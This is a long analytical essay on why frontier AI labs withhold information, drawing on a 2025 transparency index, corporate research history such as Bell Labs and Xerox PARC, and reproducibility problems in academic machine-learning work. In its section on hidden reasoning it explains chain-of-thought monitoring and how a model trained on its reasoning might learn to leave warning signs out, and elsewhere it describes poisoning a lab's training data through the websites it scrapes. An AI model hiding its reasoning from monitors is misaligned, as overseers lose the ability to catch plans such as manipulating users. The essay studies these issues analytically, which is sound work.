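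RLHF suggests that competitors adopt a published safety method when it also improves their product. This is a problem for those who defend publishing safety research, because the methods most likely to spread are also the most likely to speed up the race. Competitors may ignore a method that only adds cost, in which case publishing it does little good. Interpretability research and tests for deception are probably the best candidates for publication, since they can reveal a danger without immediately making a model more capable.

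Critics object that a lab can choose the evidence by which the public judges it. Suppose half of its internal studies are reassuring and half are worrying. If it publishes all the reassuring studies and half the worrying ones, outsiders see twice as many reassuring studies as worrying ones, even if every paper is accurate. A lab can also affect that evidence by choosing what to study. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has criticised Anthropic for focusing on possible catastrophes instead of present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors, and for using a "veneer of safety" as marketing.

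The critics' point matters more for evidence about a lab's own models than for methods. Other researchers can test a published method themselves, whatever the lab's reasons for publishing it, but they have no similar way to discover an incident that the lab left out. Researchers found the wiki case because the agents had written thousands of messages on a public website, and could not have found it if the agents had used only OpenAI's internal systems.

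## Is the secrecy for safety, competition or security?

Competition explains most of what frontier labs withhold about how they make their models, and the risk of lawsuits gives them another reason to hide their training data. Safety and security matter too, but they usually favour the same choices as a lab's commercial interest. In the few cases where they favour different choices, the labs' behaviour mostly fits the commercial motive better.

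What labs say about their own motives is useful evidence, but a company can sincerely believe in one reason while acting on another. The GPT-4 report named both competition and safety, for example. It helps to work out what a lab with only one motive would hide:

| Motive | What the lab would hide | For how long | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Methods and weights that make dangerous systems easier to build | Until defences exist | People who might misuse them, and careless rivals |
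| Competition | Costly findings that others could copy | Until rivals have caught up | Rivals, and therefore the public |
| Security | Details that help someone steal, corrupt or attack a model | As long as the lab uses the same systems | Thieves, attackers and foreign states |
| Legal exposure | The sources of the training data | As long as someone could sue | Copyright owners |
| Cost of writing up | Long papers and minor results, but not single figures | Until someone has time | Nobody in particular |

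### What the companies told the transparency index

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) is a useful source of companies' stated reasons for secrecy because they had to respond to each indicator separately. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that the company kept it private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". That answer doesn't mention safety, the reason Anthropic gave in 2023 for not publishing its capabilities research.

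Amazon simply acknowledged that it didn't disclose 33 items. Google withheld 30 and gave specific reasons for some of them:

| What Google withheld | Google's reason |
|---|---|
| Training data and how it acquired the data | Attackers could poison the data |
| Compute and architecture | It would reveal trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer the model |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to report it |
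| Total cost of the model | It is confidential business information |
| Some facts about distribution and effects on society | They are hard to measure |

Google helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, and endorses the forum's method for counting training compute, but it won't publish its own figure. The first reason it gave was that the figure, combined with other facts about the model, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It then mentioned bad actors, and described the danger as the loss of trade secrets and, "relatedly", security vulnerabilities that people might find through reverse engineering.

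Google is right that the figures reveal more in combination. Suppose it disclosed that a model took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and used 500 billion parameters per token. Rearranging the $6ND$ formula gives the number of training tokens:

$$D = \frac{C}{6N} = \frac{5 \times 10^{25}}{6 \times (500 \times 10^{9})} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

If Google disclosed how many tokens it trained Gemini on, a rival would know how it had divided its budget between a larger model and more data. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to study that question for its Chinchilla paper, so the answer is worth money. The token count would be much less useful to someone trying to make Gemini misbehave, who needs good prompts instead.

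### The safety case

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing could speed up a dangerous race. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them end up close to the leader. The leader then can't slow down without risking being overtaken.

He imagined that making a powerful AI controllable might take six more months after the rest of the system was finished. Suppose rivals would need nine months to rediscover the leader's method but only three to copy it from a paper. If the leader keeps the method secret, it can do the safety work and still finish three months ahead. If it publishes, it finishes three months behind a rival that skipped the safety work. The same applies to a safeguard that makes the system slower or less capable.

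This argument supports secrecy only if the leading lab uses its lead for safety. If the lab spends the nine months training a stronger model, the race is no safer and outsiders know less about it.

Bostrom also saw benefits in openness, such as making it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. He argued that outsiders may help more with safety than with capabilities, since developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about how well it works. He thought that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it didn't reveal too much else. A lab that followed his reasoning would withhold its algorithms and publish its safety methods, which is close to Anthropic's stated policy.

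He considered whether a project could start open and close later, when its research became dangerous. That might avoid most of the harm, because early findings would have spread anyway by then. But a lab that can close whenever it likes hasn't really committed to sharing. OpenAI's founders had privately discussed such a change a year earlier.

The other safety argument concerns misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether published research helps attackers more than defenders. They thought AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker, then publish the flaw. That works because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user.

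Misuse of AI often exploits people's habits instead of software. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice in a phone call. This works because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can send out a fix for that. Even if a program could detect fake voices, it might have to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real ones.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether labs should publish.

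A common objection to secrecy is that attackers will find things out anyway. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that secrecy can still stop many attackers, because most are less capable than the best ones. They also think researchers shouldn't justify publishing a risky paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same result, and should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

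Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a finding but couldn't have made it themselves. Who those people are depends on what the lab releases. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, and Björkegren notes the worry that no one can fix a vulnerability centrally once people have their own copies. Code helps people with less technical skill, while a scientific insight helps experts who had narrowly missed it.

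GPT-4's parameter count and training settings would be useful to companies and governments with tens of thousands of chips, but almost useless to a fraudster, who couldn't pay for the training run. Misuse is therefore a much better reason to keep weights closed than to keep training details secret. The main safety concern about publishing training details is what powerful rivals would do with them.

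### Does safety explain the silence on energy?

Ten of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of training their models. Knowing how much electricity a company used would not help anyone build a weapon, so the lack of disclosure looks like strong evidence against the safety explanation.

It's weaker than it looks, because energy use can reveal compute. Suppose a lab reported using 42 gigawatt-hours for a training run on Nvidia H100 chips. Counting cooling and other equipment, each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the run took about 30 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their top speed, the training compute was

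$$(30 \times 10^{6}) \times 3600 \times (3\text{ to }5) \times 10^{14} \approx 3\text{ to }5 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Energy use can reveal compute, so a lab that wants to hide its compute has to be vague about its energy use. But it could give a rough range without revealing much. Google didn't use this argument. It blamed the lack of a standard reporting method, but IBM and Writer still reported their energy and water use, and Meta published an emissions estimate for Llama 4 of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

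### The competitive case

A lab can need hundreds of training runs to reach a finding that its rivals could then learn by reading a paper. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever told reporters that this was the main reason for OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4. Bostrom summarises a more general argument, long made by economists, that companies have less reason to pay for research if everyone can copy a discovery immediately. On that view, some secrecy could lead to more discoveries in the long run.

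Companies also have selfish reasons to publish. Publishing helps them hire, and because copying takes time, they keep a head start even after describing a method. These benefits probably outweighed the losses when labs competed mainly for staff. Once labs also competed for customers, each published method could cost them sales.

What the labs withhold is consistent with a competitive motive. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, and no company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. These figures would interest competitors and investors but wouldn't help an attacker. But almost all of the companies published scores on capability tests, which help sell a model.

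Competition explains why labs withhold new findings better than why they keep old ones secret. If competition were the only reason, labs should publish a finding once it is too old to give them an advantage. DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers works roughly that way. But more than three years after GPT-4's release, outsiders still rely on unconfirmed figures for its size, even though DeepSeek and others have published the full designs of stronger models. OpenAI may be keeping the size secret because it reused parts of GPT-4's design in later models, but more likely it just has nothing to gain by publishing an old number.

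IBM's score of 95 shows that nearly full disclosure is possible. Writer, which keeps its model's weights private, earned every point for compute, so a company can sell a closed model and still disclose how much compute it used.

But neither company is at the frontier, so a leading lab might have much more to lose. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about compute for the models that outsiders think used the most. Either competition or safety could explain this, since those figures are probably the most valuable and those models are probably the most capable.

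### Hidden reasoning and distillation

Reasoning models give labs a new thing to hide, the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three unranked reasons for showing users only a summary of o1's chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning.

The monitoring argument has several steps:

1. OpenAI wants to read the chain of thought for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user.
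2. This works only if the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.
3. If OpenAI trained the model to make its reasoning polite or acceptable, the model might learn to leave things out.
4. OpenAI therefore leaves that text untrained, so it may contain things that users shouldn't see.

The first three steps are a good reason not to train on the chain of thought, but they don't require hiding it. OpenAI could show users the raw text and still not train on it. The best defence of the last step is that users would complain about offensive or alarming passages, and the company would then face pressure to train the model not to produce them. That justifies hiding the text from ordinary users more than from researchers who have agreed to see it unfiltered.

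OpenAI also published several full chains of thought when it announced o1. A few examples help readers understand the model, but a competitor would need far more to train on. Publishing only a few therefore fits a worry about copying. It also fits a worry about embarrassing text, since OpenAI could choose which examples to show.

Training a model on another model's reasoning, a form of distillation, works well. Alongside R1, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked reasoning generated by its own models, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Outsiders can't settle these disputes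 because they can't see the American companies' customer records or the Chinese companies' training data.

Even if the accusations are true, they justify only part of the secrecy. Someone who distils a model needs its answers, preferably with the reasoning, but doesn't need to know its size, its training data or how many chips its maker used. Hiding the chain of thought therefore makes distillation harder, but withholding a technical report doesn't. The accusation against DeepSeek came four months after OpenAI decided to hide o1's reasoning, so it can't have prompted that decision, though OpenAI may already have feared copying.

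OpenAI was still withholding its models' raw chain of thought in 2026. According to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT users see only summaries. Businesses that connect their own software to the models receive the raw chain of thought, but in an encrypted form they can't read.

OpenAI gained little time by being secretive about o1. If DeepSeek developed R1's training method independently, as it says, OpenAI kept such a method from others for only about four months.

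### The security case

Google's worry about data poisoning is reasonable. An attacker can put misleading or malicious text on websites that a lab is likely to collect data from, hoping the lab's next model will learn from it. With a list of the lab's sources, the attacker would know where to put the text.

The risk of poisoning is a reason to hide which websites a lab uses, but not the amount of data or the languages it is in. Google scored zero on the five indicators that cover such properties, while five other companies disclosed at least the size of their data. An attacker could also guess that labs use Wikipedia and other large public sites. Poisoned text can't affect a model that has finished training, so a list of the sites used to train it is dangerous only if the lab goes back to them.

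Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point, even though stolen weights would save a thief the whole cost of training. Wan and colleagues think describing these protections in general terms does little or no harm to security. If companies can describe their defences safely, they can probably give a general description of their data too.

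The security argument for secrecy is strongest when the concern is a foreign government. A lab can't publish a paper for American universities and keep it from the Chinese military, so someone who thinks China's progress is dangerous has a reason to oppose publication even if no company would lose customers. Secrecy can slow a foreign competitor, although the four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 suggest that the delay may be short. A lab with this motive should still be willing to share details confidentially with its own government.

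### The fear of copyright suits

Wan and colleagues think that ongoing lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data, although none of the reasons they list from Google and Anthropic mentions copyright. A company would be unwise to write that it was hiding its data to avoid being sued. An author who finds her book in a published list of the data has evidence for a claim, and such claims can be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors.

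If copyright were the main reason for secrecy, labs would be quiet about their data and fairly open about everything else. The table shows the share of the available points that six companies earned on several topics in 2025:

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek | Meta | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| Size and contents of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
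| Compute | 0% | 0% | 11% | 44% | 22% | 100% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

DeepSeek comes closest to the expected pattern. It discloses its architecture and a good deal about compute but little about data, so legal risk could explain much of what it withholds. Both DeepSeek and Meta release their weights, which reveal the architecture anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are about as secretive about compute as about data. Disclosing compute figures wouldn't expose them to copyright suits, so fear of such suits can explain only part of their secrecy.

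Companies have commercial reasons to hide even licensed data, which carries the least legal risk. Only IBM disclosed its licensed sources. The others may have signed confidential contracts, or they may not want the next publisher they negotiate with to know what they pay.

IBM advertises its openness and warns customers that some models learned from pirated data. A company that is confident about its data sources can gain by naming them, at least when its customers are businesses that might share the legal risk. A company's silence is therefore slightly suspicious, though it doesn't prove that the company has used pirated material.

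Disclosure carries legal risks beyond copyright. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting a model's dangers could make it easier for injured customers to sue the company. Yet fear of liability evidently doesn't stop every lab from disclosing unwelcome facts, since OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60% of the points on risks, while Google earned 20%.

### The cost of writing things up

The effort of writing up results is a good explanation for why minor findings and failed experiments go unpublished. It also helps explain why so few companies shared the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests, since cleaning up code for other people to use is tedious.

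Lack of time is a poor explanation for missing parameter counts, which take one line to report. Frontier labs also write system cards that run to hundreds of pages. AI21 Labs and Writer, both far smaller than Google, prepared full reports for the index within the few weeks allowed.

### Where the motives can't be separated

The motive for secrecy is hardest to identify for training compute. Using a frontier lab's training details takes an enormous number of chips, and the organisations that have those chips are mostly the lab's competitors. A Chinese AI company can be a commercial rival, a security concern and a careless participant in a race at once, so a lab that feared any one of these would withhold the same report from the same readers.

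The timing doesn't separate the motives either, because models became worth selling and more useful to criminals at about the same time.

Confidential disclosure is a better test, because it keeps the information away from rivals and attackers. If a lab agreed to give training details to a trusted evaluator under a strict agreement, that would still prove little, since a company that cared only about profit might do the same. A refusal would be more informative, because neither safety nor national security gives a lab much reason to hide its methods from such an evaluator.

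## Have corporate research labs closed up before?

Large American companies published less research over the period from 1980 to 2006, and some corporate labs had kept valuable methods secret long before that. But the large companies mostly cut back on research itself, whereas frontier AI labs have kept expanding their research while publishing less of it.

### Why a company publishes at all

Competitors can read a company's papers for free, so it isn't obvious why a profit-seeking company would write any. Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022), in *Why do firms publish?*, reviewed 164 studies and found five reasons:

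| Reason | How publishing helps | Share of studies that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to outside knowledge | Academics share more with people who share their own results | 35% |
| Recruitment | Scientists want a reputation outside the company | 34% |
| Reputation | Investors and partners treat a journal's acceptance as a sign of good work | 27% |
| Patent strategy | Rivals can't patent an idea that is already public | 21% |
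| Sales | Published results help to persuade regulators and customers | 17% |

The percentages reflect what scholars have studied, not how much each reason matters to companies. The last reason can also apply to complementary products. For example, a chip maker that publishes a method that needs a lot of chips may sell more of them.

In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990), the economist Nathan Rosenberg compared basic research to an "admission ticket" to academic networks, where a company's scientists hear about unpublished work. In 1995 Diana Hicks added that companies choose what to reveal. A paper can show how much a team knows while leaving out the practical know-how.

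Some evidence suggests that scientists will accept lower wages for the freedom to publish. Rotolo and colleagues cite a 2004 study of biologists looking for jobs, in which the more science-minded employers offered lower wages. A later study found that companies that restrict publishing have to pay researchers extra, especially those who trained at highly ranked institutions. A company with enough money can therefore hire good scientists and still keep their work secret.

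Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, describe the trade-off with a model of two competing companies, only one of which does research. That company should keep adding research until

$$-d_0\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial r_0}+\frac{\partial \Pi_0}{\partial d_1}\frac{\partial d_1}{\partial r_0}=\gamma$$

Here $r_0$ is the company's research, $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the amounts of innovation by the company and its rival, $\phi$ is the company's cost per unit of innovation, and $\Pi_0$ is its profit from selling products. The first term is what extra research saves the company in developing its own products. The second is normally negative, because the rival also learns from the research and takes some of the profit. Together they must cover $\gamma$, the cost of the extra research.

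Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $10 million and saves the company $14 million. The project is worth doing if a rival's use of the results costs the company $3 million, but not if it costs $6 million. This model assumes the company can't hide its results. A company that can hide them still saves the $14 million and avoids most of the loss, which is roughly what frontier labs are trying to do.

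### Bell Labs and the transistor

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which had a monopoly on most American telephone service. Its researchers didn't have to beat anyone to market, so they could spend 10 or 15 years on a new switching system, according to Marketplace's *Bell Labs the research center behind the transistor and so much more* (2022). AT&T could also afford to hire scientists during the Great Depression, when many universities couldn't. AT&T had few direct competitors, so it had little to lose when others read Bell Labs' papers.

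In 1947 three Bell Labs physicists invented the transistor, a small electronic switch and amplifier. In September 1951 Bell Labs invited about 300 scientists and engineers to a symposium on what transistors could do. The guests went home with "little idea of how to build one", according to PBS. A company had to buy a $25,000 licence to learn how.

PBS reports that 26 companies signed up, including IBM, General Electric and the then little-known Texas Instruments. The Computer History Museum's *1952* puts the number at 40. In April 1952, more than 100 of their engineers came for about a week of teaching, including a visit to the factory where AT&T's manufacturing company made transistors.

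Bell Labs had a commercial reason to share the transistor. AT&T used transistors in its telephone network, so it gained when other companies improved them. Bell Labs also had a political reason, because the government was suing AT&T under antitrust law. Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly, according to PBS.

AT&T settled the suit in 1956 by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. The settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications, probably because Bell still dominated that market. An earlier version of the study (2017) put the overall increase at 17%, mostly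 from young and small companies.

A second antitrust case broke up AT&T in 1984. The company lost its local telephone monopolies and had to compete in long-distance calls and computers. Time's *Like Building Refrigerators* reports that people began to ask what the laboratory was for. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American telecommunications patenting rose by 19%, thanks to companies unrelated to Bell. Bell's successors patented less, although they produced no fewer top inventions. Patent counts can't show whether Bell's scientists became more secretive.

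### Secrecy in chip manufacturing

Bell Labs was much more secretive about how to make transistors than about the device itself. According to the blog merjet46 (2019), it withheld a powerful method for purifying germanium, the material in early transistors, for almost two years. It revealed the method in 1952, when it published a full account of how to manufacture transistors. A Hughes Aircraft engineer also recalled, in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium*, that Bell saved its deepest processing secrets for licensees. A blog post and one man's recollections are weak evidence about a whole industry, but they agree with PBS's account of the 1951 symposium.

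Manufacturing methods suit secrecy because a competitor can buy a transistor and take it apart without learning how the maker purified the germanium. A company with a new method has three main options:

| Option | What the company reveals | What it gains | How it can lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | How the invention works | The right to stop others from using it, usually for 20 years | Rivals find another way to get the same result |
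| Trade secret | Nothing | A lead for as long as the secret lasts | Staff leave, or rivals study the product or find the method themselves |
| Publication | As much as it likes | Rivals can't patent the same idea | Anyone can use what it published |

Companies often combine patents, publication and secrecy. They can patent an invention and publish a paper on it, or patent its core and keep the production details secret. They also publish defensively. Rotolo and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which in 1994 put data on human genes in the public domain so that nobody could patent the genes and block its research.

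Like Bell Labs' 1951 symposium, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed what an invention could do without explaining how to make it. Bell Labs sold the missing knowledge to dozens of companies for a fixed fee within a year, but no frontier lab has made its rivals a similar offer.

### Xerox PARC

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) developed the first computer with a graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons that replaced typed commands. PARC's researchers showed their work to visitors from Apple in 1979. Apple and Microsoft later made fortunes from graphical interfaces, but Xerox did not. 3Com, a networking company co-founded by a former PARC researcher, also profited from the lab's work.

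Arora and colleagues point out that PARC also invented the laser printer, which earned Xerox enough to recover what it had spent on the lab, though people often say the company gave away its future. Printers were close to Xerox's main business of copiers, unlike personal computers. Secrecy might have slowed Apple down, but it wouldn't have made Xerox better at selling computers.

The Transformer was more useful to Google than the graphical interface was to Xerox, because Google could use it in translation and search. Even so, OpenAI used the design Google had published to build a more popular chatbot than Google's.

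### The measured decline of corporate science

In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi counted scientific articles published by more than 4,000 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. They found 452,297 with at least one author from these companies. Among companies that published at all, the average number of articles a year fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

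Part of that fall came from new companies that did little science. Among companies tracked over time, publications still fell by about 20% per decade, or 25% for companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s. The fall was steepest in the most influential journals. Drug and energy companies published more overall but less in those journals.

IBM published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006. Its patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006. In 1989 IBM changed how it rewarded its scientists, requiring them to earn 25% to 50% of their "points" through patents.

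These companies could have been doing as much research as before and hiding it. Arora and colleagues think that is unlikely to be the main explanation, for three reasons:

1. Companies with secrets to protect should have cut applied papers most, but they mainly cut papers in leading journals, which tend to be more basic.
2. A company that merely stops publishing should still pay for good scientists when it buys another company. But the extra amount that buyers paid for a target's scientific record fell to about zero.
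3. Basic and applied research fell from 28% of corporate research and development in 1985 to 21% in 2009, according to government data.

The first reason is the weakest because, as the researchers concede, a company can safely publish applied work that it has already patented. The other two are better evidence that companies were doing less science.

In their later study, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer tested whether a company publishes less when its rivals use its science. They checked which patents cited about 800,000 papers published by 3,807 companies from 1980 to 2015. Companies went on to publish more when their own patents cited their papers, and less when rivals' patents did.

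By one estimate, each extra citation from a typical rival was associated with about 0.21 fewer papers a year, and each extra citation from the company's own patents with about 0.33 more. At those rates, a company would start publishing fewer papers once rivals cited it about 1.6 times as often as it cited itself. Rivals' citations were as common as companies' citations of themselves in 1990 and twice as common by 2015, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021).

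The researchers don't claim that rivals' citations caused the cuts. They also measure research by publications, so a company that kept its results secret would look the same as one that did less research. The version published in 2021 treats the pattern as a reason for companies to shift from research to development, but the pattern fits secrecy equally well.

Corporate publishing hasn't declined everywhere. In *Do firms publish?*, Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano (2018) found that publications by companies in 20 industries grew by 2.3% a year from 2011 to 2015, more slowly than the world's scientific output. Rotolo and colleagues still consider it an open question whether companies are publishing less overall.

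### How closely AI fits the pattern

Jeff Dean's complaint about OpenAI reading Google's papers describes the same harm from spillovers as the economists' model. Google DeepMind's turn towards products also resembles what happened at AT&T after 1984. In both cases, a rich, dominant company supported open research until it faced serious competition.

But the AI labs are still doing research. DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, have both kept adding research and engineering staff. Arora and colleagues found that investors and buyers had come to value corporate science less. They value AI research very highly, however, which gives the labs a much stronger reason to keep it secret.

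Patents also protect AI labs less well than they protected Bell. American courts are wary of patents on abstract ideas, which can include mathematical methods. Google did get a patent on the Transformer, but OpenAI still built on the design. Training methods are even harder to protect, because a lab can't easily prove that a competitor is using its method if the competitor won't describe its own training. One lab's secrecy therefore makes patents less useful to the others and gives them another reason to keep secrets.

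Trade secrets are hard to keep in AI because employees often move between competing labs, for example from DeepMind to Anthropic. They can't legally take documents with them, but they remember what worked. California, where many of the labs are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Secrecy probably gives a lab a lead of months rather than years over its competitors. Universities may take longer to learn what the labs know, because fewer people move to them from the labs.

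The labs' appeal to safety has some precedent. According to merjet46, the American military wanted transistor technology kept secret in the early 1950s, but it also wanted several suppliers. Bell had to satisfy both demands, and licensing let it share the technology with selected companies. AI labs say they worry about a wider range of people, including their competitors, so licensing to competitors wouldn't solve that problem.

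### What opened labs up again

Bell shared its manufacturing secrets quickly because AT&T was under antitrust pressure and benefited from better transistors. The 1956 settlement then let everyone use AT&T's patents. A similar settlement would reveal little about AI models, since patents are public already and the labs' most valuable training details mostly aren't in them. A court would have to order the labs to explain their methods as well.

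Corporate science in general had not recovered by 2006. Universities and startups took over some of the work, but Arora, Belenzon and colleagues warn in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* that companies often can't easily use the knowledge universities produce.

The clearest reversal of corporate secrecy was in AI in the 2010s, when Google and Facebook let researchers publish in order to recruit them. The labs could open again if enough researchers refused to work in secret, but so far many have accepted the secrecy, along with much higher pay.

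## What has secrecy done to academic machine-learning research?

Secrecy about training data has left academics unsure what many benchmark scores mean, and secrecy about methods has probably led them to repeat work the labs had already done. Other common complaints mostly have causes besides secrecy. Academics can't rerun old experiments on closed models because companies keep the weights, and they can't build frontier models because they can't afford the chips.

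| Problem for academics | Would publishing training details fix it? | Would releasing the weights fix it? | Would more money fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company retires the model they studied | No | Yes | No |
| They can't tell whether a model trained on the test | Only if they can search the data | No | No |
| They repeat a lab's unpublished work | Mostly | Partly | No |
| They can't train a model at the frontier | No | No | Yes, but it would take a huge amount |
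| Colleagues leave for industry | Hardly | Hardly | Partly |

### Experiments nobody can rerun

Once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside can rerun an experiment that used it.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the language models that researchers had used. It counted 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models, and 77.7% of those uses involved closed commercial models. In 42% of all uses, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

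About half of the 63 papers on GPT-3 also came out after OpenAI retired that model in January 2024. OpenAI had described GPT-3's training in great detail, but the description didn't help anyone who wanted to rerun those experiments.

Open weights protect researchers from losing access to a model only if they run it themselves. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a team audited its own study, which it had finished on 11 June. By 17 August, ten of the study's 15 models were no longer available where the team had used them. One was Google's Gemma 3, an open-weight model that the team had used through a hosting service. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer could still run Gemma 3, which isn't possible with a retired closed model.

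A company can also change what researchers get without retiring a model. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, warns that the same prompt may give different results a month later. In *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (2026), the journalist Alex Heath reports that Anthropic at first passed some requests for its Fable model, including any that resembled AI research, to its Opus model without telling users. If that is right, some researchers may have published Opus's answers as Fable's.

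But academics cause most of the failures themselves. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 software engineering papers from two 2024 conferences in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*. Fifty came without usable code or data. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, the team could run only five, and it reproduced two in part and none in full. Among the 18 papers that had looked most promising, retired models caused problems in five, missing files in six, and the versions of other software in six.

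One of the five papers reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues ran the test 15 times and never got above 56%. The original paper didn't name the exact version of GPT-4, so they had to pick one, and they can't tell whether the version explains the gap. Authors could prevent this problem by reporting the exact version they used.

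Even a single version of a model gives different results from run to run. Another of the five studies tested whether GPT-3.5 could spot security flaws in code, and the original researchers ran their test only twice. Over 30 later runs with the same settings, the share of GPT-3.5's warnings that were correct ranged from 50% to 82%.

### Not knowing whether the model has seen the test

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model can answer 60% of questions it has never seen. If 200 of the benchmark's questions were in its training data, and it gets 95% of those right, its score is

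$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 95\% = 67\%$$

A competitor that scores 65% without any overlap is the better model, but it ranks lower. More generally, if $f$ is the share of questions the model has seen, $m$ its score on those and $a$ its score on the rest, the published score is

$$S = (1-f)\,a + f\,m$$

Outsiders see only $S$. If the model had seen 40% of the questions, the same 67% score would mean it could answer only about 48% of new ones.

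In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) checked the flagship models of 30 developers. Four developers had released their training data, so anyone could search it for test questions. Another five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple) had published an analysis of overlap or explained how they filtered test questions out. The other 21 had published benchmark scores but not enough information on overlap to interpret the scores.

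Disclosure seems to have worsened since then. The first four of those five companies were also in the 2025 transparency index, and Wan and colleagues found that no company in it adequately disclosed overlap for its newer model. The two teams may have applied different standards. Wan and colleagues also found that only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts outsiders would need to rerun their capability tests.

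The best-known example of suspected overlap between training and test data is GPT-4. An outsider found that it solved all ten of the pre-2021 Codeforces programming problems he tried but none of the more recent ones. The newer problems may have been harder, but a drop from ten to zero is hard to explain that way. Zhang and colleagues wrongly write that OpenAI had claimed a state-of-the-art result on Codeforces; the GPT-4 report ranked the model below the 5th percentile. They also argue that overlap figures would have revealed the problem. But GPT-4 is one of the five models they credit with publishing an overlap analysis, so publishing one evidently isn't enough, and outsiders also need to be able to search the training data.

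Without access to the training data, researchers can look for traces of it in the model's answers. For example, they can give the model the start of a benchmark question and see whether it completes it word for word. This test detects only text the model has memorised, and a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it. A company can also filter out answers that repeat the training data, which would hide even memorised questions.

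Some of the overlap between test questions and training data may come from academics. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed 212 papers from ChatGPT's first year that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers had pasted their test questions into the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what users typed. This exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets. That figure may be too high, because the reviewers assumed that a paper had used the whole dataset unless it mentioned using a sample. Only OpenAI could confirm whether it trained on any of the examples.

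Researchers can avoid the problem by writing new questions after the period a model's training data covers, or by keeping their questions private. New questions work only until companies train the next models on more recent data. If the questions are private, everyone else has to trust whoever wrote the test.

### Repeated work and small models

It is hard to measure how much of the labs' work academics repeat, because that would require comparing academic papers with results the labs never published. Reasoning models are probably the clearest case of repeated work. In the four months between the release of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's paper on R1, anyone outside the labs who wanted to train such a model had to work out a method from scratch.

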